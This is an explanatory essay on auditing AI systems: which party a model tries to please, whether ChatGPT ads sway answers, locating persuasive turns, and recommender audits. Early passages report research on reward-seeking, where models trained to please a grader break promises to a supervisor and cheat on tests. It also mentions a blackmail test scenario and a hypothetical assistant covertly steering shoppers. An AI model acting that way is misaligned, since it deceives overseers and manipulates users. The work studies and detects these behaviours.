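The model's beliefs about both parties' preferences have to change together. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes early experiments that changed the belief about only one party. One test model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law favoured a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it adopted the style. This looked like obedience to the EU, although the model was still trying to please the leadership.

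The researchers applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training. Each stage required 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew during training, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions had merely become better at absorbing documents, since that should have widened the other gaps too.

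A further experiment set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then could not complete the task without it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
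| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both of the early version's rates were well below its rate before it read any documents. A before-and-after comparison would therefore have suggested that the model became more honest by learning that the grader rewards completion. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general. Because both copies read about honesty, the swap largely removes this effect.

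To check the method, they trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps identified the right party every time. On three other tests, the version trained to please the user still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and training moved the gap towards the user. The sign of a gap can therefore mislead, so it is safer to compare the gap with that of an earlier version. Training to cheat on tests had a clearer effect, raising the average grader gap on one feature from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

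The same design could show whether a shop's assistant favours whichever laptop it believes earns the shop more. One copy of the model would learn that laptop A pays the higher commission and that shoppers prefer laptop B, and the other copy would learn the reverse. The auditor would need permission to train these copies. The result would apply only to the kinds of conversation tested, as Højmark and colleagues stress about their own coding tests.

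### Do advertisements influence ChatGPT's answers?

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and had extended them to several other countries by August. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company promises, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier interactions with ads, and shows them labeled and separate from the answer. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) calls a reply a generative advertisement if the system conditions it on sponsored information as well as the user's request, so OpenAI is in effect denying that ChatGPT's answers are generative advertisements.

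Comparing ChatGPT with another company's assistant would reveal little about whether advertising affects ChatGPT's answers, since the two differ in far more than advertising. Outsiders can't edit ChatGPT's instructions, but they can put an advertisement into a prompt, as in the drug experiment. That experiment suggests that answers probably would change if advertisements reached the model's input. OpenAI's claim therefore depends on keeping advertisements out of that input, including the conversation history that the model reads before its next reply.

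The most practical test compares ChatGPT accounts with and without advertisements. Free and Go accounts show them and Plus and Pro accounts do not, but paid accounts may also give access to different models. Free users can opt out of advertisements in exchange for fewer daily messages, which allows a comparison within one tier. An auditor could open Free accounts, opt out a random half, and send the same questions from both halves on the same days. The auditor would then compare how often each half's answers recommend a product whose maker advertises on ChatGPT. The auditor has to use real accounts rather than the API. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put the same questions to ChatGPT's website and to its API, the two sets of sources shared only 12% of their web domains on average.

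A difference between the two halves would be evidence against OpenAI's claim, but a small one would be hard to detect. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, a study by the search-marketing software company SE Ranking, found advertisements on 25.9% of commercial prompts. The study used 50,000 prompts in 20 categories, according to Kitson's *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (2026). If every advertisement had the same 12.6-point effect as in the drug experiment, the average effect over all commercial prompts would be only 3.3 points. The auditor would then need about 3,400 answers per group, instead of about 240, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

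The auditor could reduce the number by using only questions that drew advertisements in a pilot run. Comparing answers that happened to come with an advertisement against those that did not would be a mistake, because OpenAI matches advertisements to the conversation, and a conversation that already favours meal kits may attract an advertisement for them.

The independent audits published in 2026 were mostly about questions other than steering. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes one by Emma Lurie and colleagues, who ran 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 advertisements. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, by three of the auditors (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), also presents the audit as a study of who sees advertisements. The advertisements were clearly separate from the answers, but visual separation doesn't establish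 that the answers are independent of the advertising. Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive advertisements, which is another reason to choose at random which accounts to opt out of advertising. Otherwise the two groups could differ in income as well as advertising.

SE Ranking found that in 96.4% of cases, the advertiser was not among the sources cited in the answer, so buying an advertisement is unlikely to routinely lead to a citation. But SE Ranking had no comparison without advertisements, so the 3.6% could be higher or lower than the rate at which advertisers would have been cited anyway. An answer can also recommend a company without citing its website.

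Advertisements could also affect answers through the user. Someone who sees an advertisement for laptop A may ask about A next, and later answers will discuss it more. The local difference would be zero, because ChatGPT would give the same reply to the same history, but the total difference would be positive. OpenAI could fairly say that its claim concerns only the local difference. Simulated accounts that send fixed questions would not detect this effect on the total difference.

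A larger gap is that accounts with and without advertisements may use the same model. If OpenAI trained that model to favour advertisers, both groups would receive the tilted answers and the comparison would show no difference. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users cannot audit for such changes without access to the training data or the fine-tuning process. That seems too pessimistic, because a change in the model can still show up in its answers over time, although its cause is hard to identify. *ChatGPT changed their algorithm 46 days before announcing ads*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reports a shift, starting on 1 December 2025, in how visible 43 brands were in ChatGPT's answers. A routine model update or the holiday shopping season could also explain that shift.

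Swapping the objective offers a better chance of catching a change that affects all accounts. Two laptop makers could agree to let a random draw decide each week which of them advertises. The auditor would then ask for laptop recommendations from accounts that have opted out. If the recommendations followed the draw, advertising would be influencing them through something all accounts share, such as the search results the model reads. The test would have to run for many weeks, and it could only detect influences that change as quickly as the advertising does. A model that OpenAI had trained once to favour large advertisers, or to suggest buying a new laptop over repairing the old one, would give the same answers every week. Detecting that would require an otherwise identical model without that training, which only OpenAI could supply.

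### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What it isolates | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Next reply to one shared history | How differently two systems respond at that point | Effects that work through earlier messages |
| Separate conversations | The total effect, including the user's reactions | Which message produced it |
| Different model | The effect of replacing one model with the other | Which of their many differences is responsible |
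| One instruction removed | What the instruction adds to the rest of the prompt | A cause with a backup, or a lean from training |
| Several elements removed in all combinations | The effect of each element alone and together | The effect of anything the auditor did not list |
| Favoured product swapped | How far recommendations follow the favoured product | A lean that stays the same in both versions |
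| Opposite beliefs trained into two copies | Which party's supposed preferences the model follows | Behaviour in kinds of conversation not tested |
| Accounts with and without advertisements | The effect of receiving advertisements | A change to the model that both groups use |
| Advertiser swapped at random each week | Whether answers follow current advertising, even in accounts without it | A lasting tilt that does not depend on who is advertising |

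## Finding the turn at which the conversation changed course

The +18 points for the laptops don't show which message made the difference. Researchers have developed four methods that help locate such a message, and each addresses a different question.

| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Redirection | Did this message change what the other person talked about next? |
| Resampling | How much more likely was the outcome after this message than before it? |
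| Replay with an edit | What would the assistant have done later if it had not written this message, given the same user messages? |
| Pivotal moments | How much could depend on the next reply, whatever it turns out to be? |

An invented conversation helps compare them. The shop's assistant, which is instructed to favour the lighter laptop, A, asks a shopper what she needs a laptop for. She says spreadsheets. The assistant asks whether she travels much, and she says most weeks. It recommends A, and she chooses it.

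### Redirection

Nguyen, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a turn for the better*, measured how far a message redirects a conversation, using text-based sessions from the therapy platform Talkspace. By their definition, redirection requires the speaker to try to change the direction and the other person to go along with it. In one of their examples, a therapist redirects the conversation by asking where a patient's strong reaction to being alone comes from, and the patient begins to talk about family. In another, the therapist asks whom the patient will speak to first, but the attempt fails because the patient ignores the question.

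The measure compares two probabilities from a language model. P is the probability of the actual reply, given the latest message from each speaker. Q is the probability of the same reply if the speaker had only repeated their own previous message. Redirection is the logarithm of the ratio between the two odds:

R = ln( [P / (1 − P)] / [Q / (1 − Q)] ).

Suppose the model assigns the shopper's reply, "most weeks", a probability of 0.02 after the question about travel, and 0.005 if the assistant instead asks again what the laptop is for. The odds are about 0.0204 and 0.0050, their ratio is about 4.1, and R is about 1.4. An R of zero would mean the reply was equally likely after either question.

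Nguyen and colleagues rejected comparing the message with no message at all. Without a message, the patient would be replying to themselves, which people seldom do, so the model would assign the reply an artificially low probability and nearly every message would appear to redirect the conversation. The two probabilities would also rest on different amounts of context, since P includes a message from each speaker. Repetition has a similar but milder weakness. People rarely repeat a question that someone has just answered, so the model may assign a lower probability to any sensible reply that follows such a repetition.

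The average score in real sessions was 6.40. When the researchers shuffled the messages within each session, it fell to −0.025, so the measure depends on message order. To test whether it picks out the right messages, one of the researchers read ten pairs of excerpts without knowing which measure had selected them, and judged which excerpt in each pair contained more redirection. The judgements agreed with the measure all ten times, compared with eight out of ten for a simpler measure based on similarity of wording. But each pair contained the highest- and lowest-scoring messages in a therapy, so these were easy cases, and ten pairs are too few to show which measure is better.

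Redirection doesn't measure movement toward a particular outcome, so a question about screen size could score as high as the question about travel without making anyone more likely to choose A. Its advantage is that it needs only a transcript and a language model. An auditor could use it to find the messages that set the subject, then test those messages with a method that measures the outcome.

### Resampling after every message

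To see how the outcome became likely, the auditor can stop the conversation after each message, generate many continuations from that point, and count how many end with the shopper choosing A. These could be the results:

| Point in the conversation | Chance that she chooses A | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | |
| Assistant asks what the laptop is for | 0.52 | +0.02 |
| Shopper says spreadsheets | 0.49 | −0.03 |
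| Assistant asks whether she travels much | 0.70 | +0.21 |
| Shopper says most weeks | 0.74 | +0.04 |
| Assistant recommends A | 0.75 | +0.01 |
| Shopper chooses A | 1.00 | +0.25 |

The assistant's three messages add 0.24, of which 0.21 comes from the second. The recommendation adds almost nothing, because an assistant that knew about the travel would probably have recommended A anyway.

With 100 continuations at each point, the standard error of each change is about 0.07. The change of +0.21 would stand out, but the smaller changes could easily be noise. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 5,000 continuations at each point.

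### Which assistant should continue the conversation?

The continuations must come from the reference, which is the assistant without the seller's instruction. If they came from the instructed assistant, the chance of A at the start would already include the instruction's average effect. The changes after the assistant's messages would then average zero, however strongly it steered the conversation.

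When the chance of A is calculated with the reference continuing the conversation, the changes in any one conversation add up to the final outcome (1 for A, 0 for B) minus the chance at the start, because each change begins where the last one ended. If 68% of the instructed assistant's shoppers choose A, compared with 50% under the reference, the changes add up to 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average over many conversations. The shoppers' messages contribute nothing to this average, because the chance before a shopper writes is already an average over what shoppers might write at that point. The assistant's messages therefore account for all 0.18, and the total effect splits into one term for each of its turns.

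Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved this result, now known as the performance difference lemma, for programs that learn from rewards. Their version covers an endless sequence of steps. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, gives a short proof and, as an exercise, the version for a fixed number of steps, which suits a conversation:

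J(π) − J(π₀) = Σ_t E_π[ Q₀(H_t, A_t) − V₀(H_t) ].

J is the share of shoppers who choose A, π is the instructed assistant and π₀ is the reference. V₀(h) is the chance that the shopper chooses A if the reference continues from history h, and Q₀(h, a) is the same chance after the assistant adds message a. E_π is an average over conversations that the *instructed* assistant held.

The travel question from the previous section illustrates the split. The instructed assistant asks it in 80% of conversations, and the reference recommends A 64% of the time after the question and 44% of the time without it. If the instructed assistant decides whether to ask and the reference then takes over, the assistant recommends A in 0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 44 = 60% of conversations. The decision to ask therefore adds 10 points to the original 50%. The later messages add 8 points, which is the local difference averaged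 over the instructed assistant's histories, for a total of 18. Averaging over the reference's histories instead would give 13 points for the later messages, and the parts would add up to 23 rather than 18.

The auditor could also validly split the 18 points by reversing the roles, taking the histories from the reference and letting the instructed assistant continue. The travel question would then account for 5 points and the later messages for 13. The instructed assistant often recommends A even if it hasn't asked about travel, so asking makes less difference when that assistant continues. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) makes a similar distinction for software agents, defining an intervention's effect differently depending on whether further interventions may follow it.

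One compromise is the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be switched on. It would give 7.5 points to the travel question and 10.5 to the later messages. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) estimates such values for steps that interact in an agent's run. The average treats both steps equally but hides why the two estimates for the travel question disagree, so an auditor should also report the original 10 and 5 points.

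### Reading a single transcript

In a transcript that ends in A, the probability of A must rise from 0.50 to 1, even if nobody steered the conversation. An auditor who collects only such transcripts will therefore see a rise in every one. The average in the lemma includes conversations that ended in B, and the auditor's sample should too.

A jump after one message can also be due to luck, since the reference might have asked about travel as well. To check, the auditor can go back to the point where the chance was 0.49 and sample many messages from the instructed assistant. If the chance of A after those messages averages 0.60, then 0.11 of the jump comes from the assistant's policy at that point and the other 0.10 from the particular message it sent.

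Researchers can't return a real shopper to an earlier point in a conversation, so the continuations need a simulated user, and the results depend on how accurate the simulation is. Researchers can instead ask real people for their views as the conversation goes on. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had people rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 after each message from GPT-5, which was trying to change their minds. In a group of 84, about half barely changed their ratings. The others changed theirs substantially early on, then drifted partway back, which a survey given only before and after the conversation would have missed.

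These ratings show when people's views moved, but the message just before a change didn't necessarily cause it. People may be responding to something they read two messages earlier, or to being asked the same question repeatedly. Moore and colleagues also had a control group that discussed an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. An auditor could compare the ratings at each turn with those at the same turn in such a group.

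### Testing for a sudden change

When a path contains hundreds of points, the auditor needs a rule for deciding which jumps are real. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, used change-point detection on answers from GPT-3.5. At every token of an answer, they generated 30 continuations from each of up to ten alternative tokens that the model gave a probability of at least 5%. They weighted the final answers by their probabilities to get a distribution of answers at every token, then calculated how far each distribution was from the one at the start.

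A statistical model then fitted straight lines to this series and estimated where the breaks between them fell. The researchers concluded that an answer contained a sudden change if at least one break was more than nine times as probable as none.

In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress. The correct name, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely answer until the 34th token, when the model wrote "Mia" in its first step of reasoning. From then on, nearly all continuations gave the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Breaks like this appeared in 63% of answers to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 43% of answers to general-knowledge questions, 7% of short stories and none of the answers about coin flips. Each analysis used about a million tokens and cost about two dollars.

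An auditor would need to change the method in two ways. First, a steering audit needs continuations from the reference. Bigelow and colleagues let the same model continue its own answers, which shows where an answer became settled but not whether an instruction settled it. Second, the auditor needs to track the direction of a change, which distance from the start doesn't show. If the chance of A began at 0.50 and then fell suddenly from 0.70 to 0.30, the distance would be the same before and after, and the test would miss the reversal. When the choice is between two laptops, the auditor can apply the test to the chance of A instead.

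The method also needs many data points. The conversation with the shopper has only seven, so a change-point model would have little data unless the auditor also resampled within the assistant's messages.

### Editing one message and replaying the rest

Replay starts from a past conversation. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replace one of the assistant's earlier messages with the word "Acknowledged", keep the user's recorded messages, and have the model generate its later replies again. They call this method Turn Surgery.

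The conversations involved tasks such as programming, mathematics and database queries. A simulated user revealed each task piece by piece, and all five models did worse on average than when they received the whole task at once. The researchers selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse and edited the assistant's messages one at a time. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit improved the final result. In about two-thirds of those, several different edits did. The effect of an edit was almost unrelated to how close the message was to the end, so the assistant's last message before a failure isn't a reliable place to look for the cause.

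The 63.7% probably overstates how often an earlier message caused the failure. The researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, and rerunning a bad conversation sometimes produces a better result even without an edit. They also tried about six edits per conversation. If each rerun had a 10% chance of success by luck alone, 47% of the conversations would have at least one success.

Li and colleagues therefore also replayed 40 Qwen3-14B conversations without the edit. On a scale from 0 to 1, edited replays scored an average of 0.085 higher than unedited ones. Of 219 edits, 57 did better than the unedited replay, 127 made no difference and 35 did worse. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the edit, but the control doesn't show what the 63.7% would be after correction. They also repeated the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations. Even at temperature zero, all three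 runs gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) in only 71.7% of the conversations.

These are scores on tasks, such as whether a program passes its tests. They show that an assistant's earlier messages influence its later work, but they don't measure persuasion.

Replay also keeps the user's messages as recorded, so even without the question about travel, the shopper still says "most weeks" and the assistant still learns that a light laptop would suit her. Replay might therefore find no effect for the message that mattered most in the resampled path. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) describes the same pattern in software agents, where a step may have almost no direct effect but a large total effect because it changes what a later step does. Replay also can't use the shopper's purchase as the outcome, because her choice is one of the recorded messages, so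 the outcome has to be something the assistant produces, such as its final recommendation.

Letting a simulated user respond to the edit removes this restriction. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, a 2026 audit of chatbots in mental-health conversations, found where a simulated conversation became risky and ran it twice from there, once with the chatbot's first concerning reply and once with a calmer reply in its place. The results suggest that rewriting one message early in an escalation can reduce the harmful behaviour that follows.

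### What to put in place of the message

A shop assistant would not normally reply "Acknowledged" to a customer, so the model may behave oddly after such a reply. For this reason, *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* resamples steps instead of removing them.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that it matters whether inserted sentences are handwritten or come from the model itself. The study examined the reasoning that models write out before acting, in a test scenario where a model could blackmail someone. Inserting handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern changed the decision little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

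For a steering audit, the natural replacement is a message that the reference assistant writes from the same history, since the shopper would otherwise have read such a message. The auditor should draw several of these and also redraw the message from the instructed assistant as a control. *Causal Agent Replay* uses this redraw from an unchanged policy as its null intervention, because it shows how much the outcome varies by chance alone.

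Redrawing can also produce nearly the same message again, which leaves little to compare. *Thought Anchors* (2025) therefore counts only the redrawn sentences that differ in meaning from the original. Even then, the idea may return later. If the assistant doesn't mention that A is light in its second message, it may do so in its third. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the rest of the text. An auditor who stops after one edit measures the effect of that message, but may greatly underestimate the effect of the argument in it.

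### Moments when the next reply could matter most

The methods so far look back at a message somebody has sent. Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Hanging in the Balance*, look for pivotal moments, at which the outcome depends heavily on a reply that nobody has written yet. A language model generates likely replies u′, and a second model forecasts the outcome after each one. The score for the moment after message k is the variance of those forecasts:

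PIV_k = Var_{u′}[ P(outcome | u₁, …, u_k, u′) ].

Suppose the shopper asks which laptop the assistant would buy. Of four likely replies, two would lead to a 0.90 chance of A and two to a 0.10 chance, so the variance is 0.16. If she asks about delivery instead, the four replies might lead to chances of 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68, for a variance of 0.0002. A question can have many possible replies and still have a low variance. People can answer "What is your name?" in thousands of ways, but the answer rarely changes how a conversation ends.

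The researchers applied this measure to Crisis Text Line, the counselling service that Zhang and colleagues also studied. Their forecasting model predicted with 73% accuracy whether the person in distress would abandon the conversation. Counsellors took 102.0 seconds to reply at the most pivotal moments and 94.5 seconds at the least pivotal, but did not write longer replies. One of the researchers compared the most and least pivotal moments in 20 conversations and agreed with the measure in 16.

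In sessions that ended well, the forecast tended to improve after the counsellor's reply at a pivotal moment, and in abandoned sessions it tended to worsen. Nguyen and colleagues say this result isn't circular, because the measure doesn't use the actual outcome, and they don't claim that the replies caused the difference. Even as a correlation, the result is weaker than it sounds, because any forecast that is better than chance will on average move towards the actual outcome, and the movement will tend to be largest where the forecast varies most. The change they measured also includes the distressed person's next message, so it can't be credited to the counsellor alone.

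This method suits a supervisor who wants a warning before the next reply, but it can mislead an auditor. If the instructed assistant always asks about travel at its second turn and the reference never does, the variance for each assistant could be close to zero even though they differ most at that turn. This happens because the measure depends on variety among the possible replies, which consistent steering reduces. Drawing those replies from both assistants would reveal the difference.

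### Why the methods point to different turns

A reader can see when someone agrees, but the argument that convinced them may have come much earlier. *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, a 2025 study of persuasion in dialogues, had GPT-4.1 read conversations and mark the turn at which persuasion occurred. In one collection the model usually chose the final turn, and in another its choices were spread over the middle turns. In the laptop conversation, a reader given the same task would probably mark the shopper's choice of A, while resampling identifies the earlier question about travel.

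It may also be possible to correct a mistake after the turn where it happened. *PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that carries out household tasks in a text-based game, where a program can work out the best next action at any point. In replays of 72 failed attempts that each contained an action that set the agent back, replacing the first such action with the best one raised the success rate from 8% to 59%. Leaving the mistake in place and supplying the best action at each of the next two turns raised it to 58%.

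These gains of 51 and 50 points come from rescuing many of the same attempts, so they can't be read as shares of the blame. Added together, they would take the success rate above 100%. Similarly, a shop assistant that asked a leading question about travel could make up for it in the next message by pointing out that B is only slightly heavier. That would be useful to whoever maintains the assistant, but it wouldn't make the later message the source of the shift.

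The choice of method should depend on the purpose. Resampling with reference continuations is the best of the four for attributing the effect of an instruction, because its terms add up to the total effect. An auditor who wants to repair the assistant should test edits at several turns, including some after the one with the largest jump. If the methods disagree, reporting the question each was used to answer is more useful than counting how many identified the same turn.

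### When many turns each have a small influence

Sometimes no turn stands out. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, removed the hint from the question, and had the model continue 100 times from each cut. This is the same design as taking the history from an instructed assistant and the continuations from the reference.

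The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually as more of the reasoning was included. Some rise was inevitable because the researchers chose reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, but it could have come in a single jump. The hint seems to have biased many small decisions, including whether to reconsider. When the model had seen the hint, it wrote the word "Wait" 30% less often.

If the +18 points for the laptops came from nine messages that each added 2, a search for a single turning point would mostly pick out noise. The auditor would do better to report the whole path, averaged over many conversations, and say that the shift built up gradually. Editing several messages at once can then test whether, for example, the first half of the conversation matters more than the second. The average result of such an edit may hide opposite effects on different kinds of task, though. When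 Li and colleagues replaced all the assistant's earlier messages with "Acknowledged", the average score rose by only 0.027, but it rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming.

Another option is to pool similar messages from different conversations. Macar and colleagues did this with a model that decided whether to interview job applicants. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 pieces of reasoning, continued each only once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences together. They then averaged the change in the chance of a "yes" within each group. Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified, for instance, made a "no" much more likely.

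In the laptop example, the groups might be questions about travel, remarks about weight and warnings about B's battery. With 5,000 messages of one kind, generating one continuation from just before each message and one from just after is enough to estimate their average effect with a standard error of about one percentage point. We can't use this average to identify which remark changed a particular shopper's mind.

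## Separating the system's pull from the user's own choices

A shopper who ends up with laptop A may have wanted it before the conversation began. Auditors of recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products a site shows, faced this problem before auditors of chatbots did. What people watch on YouTube reflects both their taste and the site's recommendations. People often choose from what the site offers, and what it offers depends on what they have already watched.

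*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) explains that earlier studies tended to capture either the system's recommendations or the user's choices. Some researchers followed recommendations blindly and found them ideologically biased, but this doesn't show what a real person would have watched otherwise. Others tracked real people for months and found that their viewing of "radical" videos did not increase on average. Their records of what people clicked on didn't include what YouTube had recommended to them.

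### Counterfactual bots

Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two approaches. They took real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. For each history they selected, the experiment ran as follows:

1. Four bots log in to YouTube accounts with cleared histories and watch the same 60 videos that the real person watched. YouTube now has the same information about all four.
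2. One bot, the control, watches the person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three stop imitating the person and follow a rule for 60 videos. One always plays the top video in the sidebar, one picks at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picks at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
4. The researchers score each video by the political leaning of its channel, with positive scores for the right, and subtract:

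preference = control bot's average score − rule-following bot's average score.

If the control bot averages 0.20 and a rule-following bot averages 0.08, the gap is 0.12, or 1.5 standard deviations of the scores. This means the person's own viewing was further right than what the recommender would have shown someone with the same history who only followed its recommendations.

The sample had 125 histories. Of these, 32 were centrist and 93 contained mostly far-right political content. The researchers divided the 93 into low, medium and high groups. Far-right histories made up only about 1% of the full set from which the sample was drawn, so a random sample would have included too few to study.

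For centrists, the four bots ended up with similar videos. For far-right viewers, all three rules led to more moderate videos than the person had watched, and the gap grew with the amount of far-right content in the person's history. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. The researchers also fitted an equation to the gap and took its positive intercept as confirmation that recommendations moderate what people watch. But as they wrote it, the intercept is the predicted gap for someone who had watched no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos. Hardly anyone in this sample had such a history, so the comparison between groups is better evidence.

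Another experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right user's watch history, then switched to videos from a centrist user's. Within about 30 more videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like a centrist's, but a few far-right videos still appeared on the homepage after 90.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's viewing mostly reflects their own preferences. Their subtraction supports the narrower claim that these far-right viewers would have watched more moderate videos if they had left every choice to the recommender. It doesn't show what they would have watched without a recommender. The control bot copies someone who used YouTube with its recommendations, so its score already includes any influence they had on that person. If recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos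 years earlier, the subtraction would count those videos as preference.

Real viewers don't choose videos the way a rule-following bot does. Suppose one of 30 recommendations is extreme and a partisan viewer always picks it. The recommender supplied that video, but a bot choosing at random will usually pick another.

The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The results apply only to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019, so a 2018 finding of radicalising recommendations could also be correct.

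### Random recommendations as a baseline

Another way to remove the recommender's influence is to have it recommend at random. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted to know how people's preferences would change "naturally", ideally by observing users who could see and consider all the available content. Since no user can do that, they approximated these changes with the ones that would occur under random recommendations.

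They then measured how far another recommender, π, departs from those changes:

D = Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t^π − x_t · u_t^random ].

Here x_t is the item the user chooses at step t, u_t^π is the user's preferences after using π, and u_t^random is what those preferences would have been after random recommendations. Items and preferences are both lists of numbers, and their dot product is the item's value to the user. If a video is worth 8 to the user after using π and would have been worth 3 after random recommendations, it adds 5 to D.

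Preferences are not directly observable, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They trained one recommender only to maximise long-term engagement and another to choose items that users would also have valued under both their initial and their "natural" preferences.

| Total value of the chosen items | Trained on engagement only | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Under the preferences users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
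| Under their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under their "natural" preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The engagement-only recommender pushed users towards preferences that were easy to satisfy, and the items it recommended had negative value when judged by the preferences those users would otherwise have had. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. The second recommender was trained to achieve the gains in the lower rows, so they show that the penalty works as designed in this simulation. The researchers had set up the simulation so that changing users' preferences would increase engagement.

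Carroll and colleagues call the penalty conservative because it discourages any change that doesn't resemble one on a short list of safe changes. Someone who discovers jazz through good recommendations departs from the random baseline, as does someone drawn into a conspiracy theory, so the penalty will also count against some harmless recommenders.

Like any baseline, random recommendations can't reveal an influence that is also present in the system they are compared with. If most videos on a site praise laptop A, random viewing can itself lead users to prefer it, and that preference will count as natural.

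### Ranked and chronological feeds

Experiments on social media usually compare a feed ranked by an algorithm with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Bocconi University's *Does X’s algorithm push politics right* describes a study run with Meta during the 2020 US election, in which switching off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes.

In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used the platform more and moved towards conservative positions. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations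 into Donald Trump unacceptable, according to a passage quoted in a blog post about the study. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch significantly affected hostility between supporters of the two parties.

One explanation is that the algorithm's effects persist after it is switched off. Users of the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after returning to chronological order, according to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026). Their chronological feed therefore differed from the one they would have had without the algorithm. The earlier studies with Meta could not establish whether exposure before the experiment had already shaped people's views, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*.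 The people who started on the chronological feed may also have already been different from the others, which could explain part of the asymmetry.

Chronological order is itself a choice about what people see, and it favours accounts that post often. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter before it became X, explains that the chronological feed showed only posts and retweets from accounts the user followed, while the engagement-ranked feed also showed posts from strangers. Switching between them therefore changed both the order of posts and the pool they came from. A third feed, ranked by engagement but limited to followed accounts, would separate these effects.

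The comparison can also change with time. In simulations from *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions*, a chronological feed reduced engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user but increased it in about a third of the months. A one-month experiment could therefore have found either an increase or a decrease.

People may also spend less time on a chronological feed, so differences in attitudes could partly reflect how much they read. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, says engagement can fall by half (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He has an interest in saying so, since Australia was consulting on whether to make platforms offer such a feed.

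Such experiments also miss the effect of ranking on what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking what kind of post spreads and gradually change their posts as a result. Everyone in an experiment, including those with a chronological feed, reads posts by people who have learned this.

Researchers can avoid treating chronological order as neutral by comparing ranking rules with each other. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankers in a field experiment with 9,386 users, and four of the five were designed to reduce polarisation. Such comparisons suit a platform that has to rank posts somehow and needs to choose a rule.

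### Responsibility relative to a list of alternatives

"The algorithm" may also consist of many parts, each with its own alternatives. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined recommenders in which nine programs, called routes, each nominate up to 200 items. A merging step combines the nominations, and a ranking model displays the top ten.

Before the audit, a reviewer writes an "accountability contract". In it, the reviewer names the disputed event, such as a film missing from someone's top ten, and lists the settings that may be changed, with an owner and one alternative for each. The reviewer also specifies which later steps the auditor must rerun after a change. In most of these tests, the alternative was to switch a route off.

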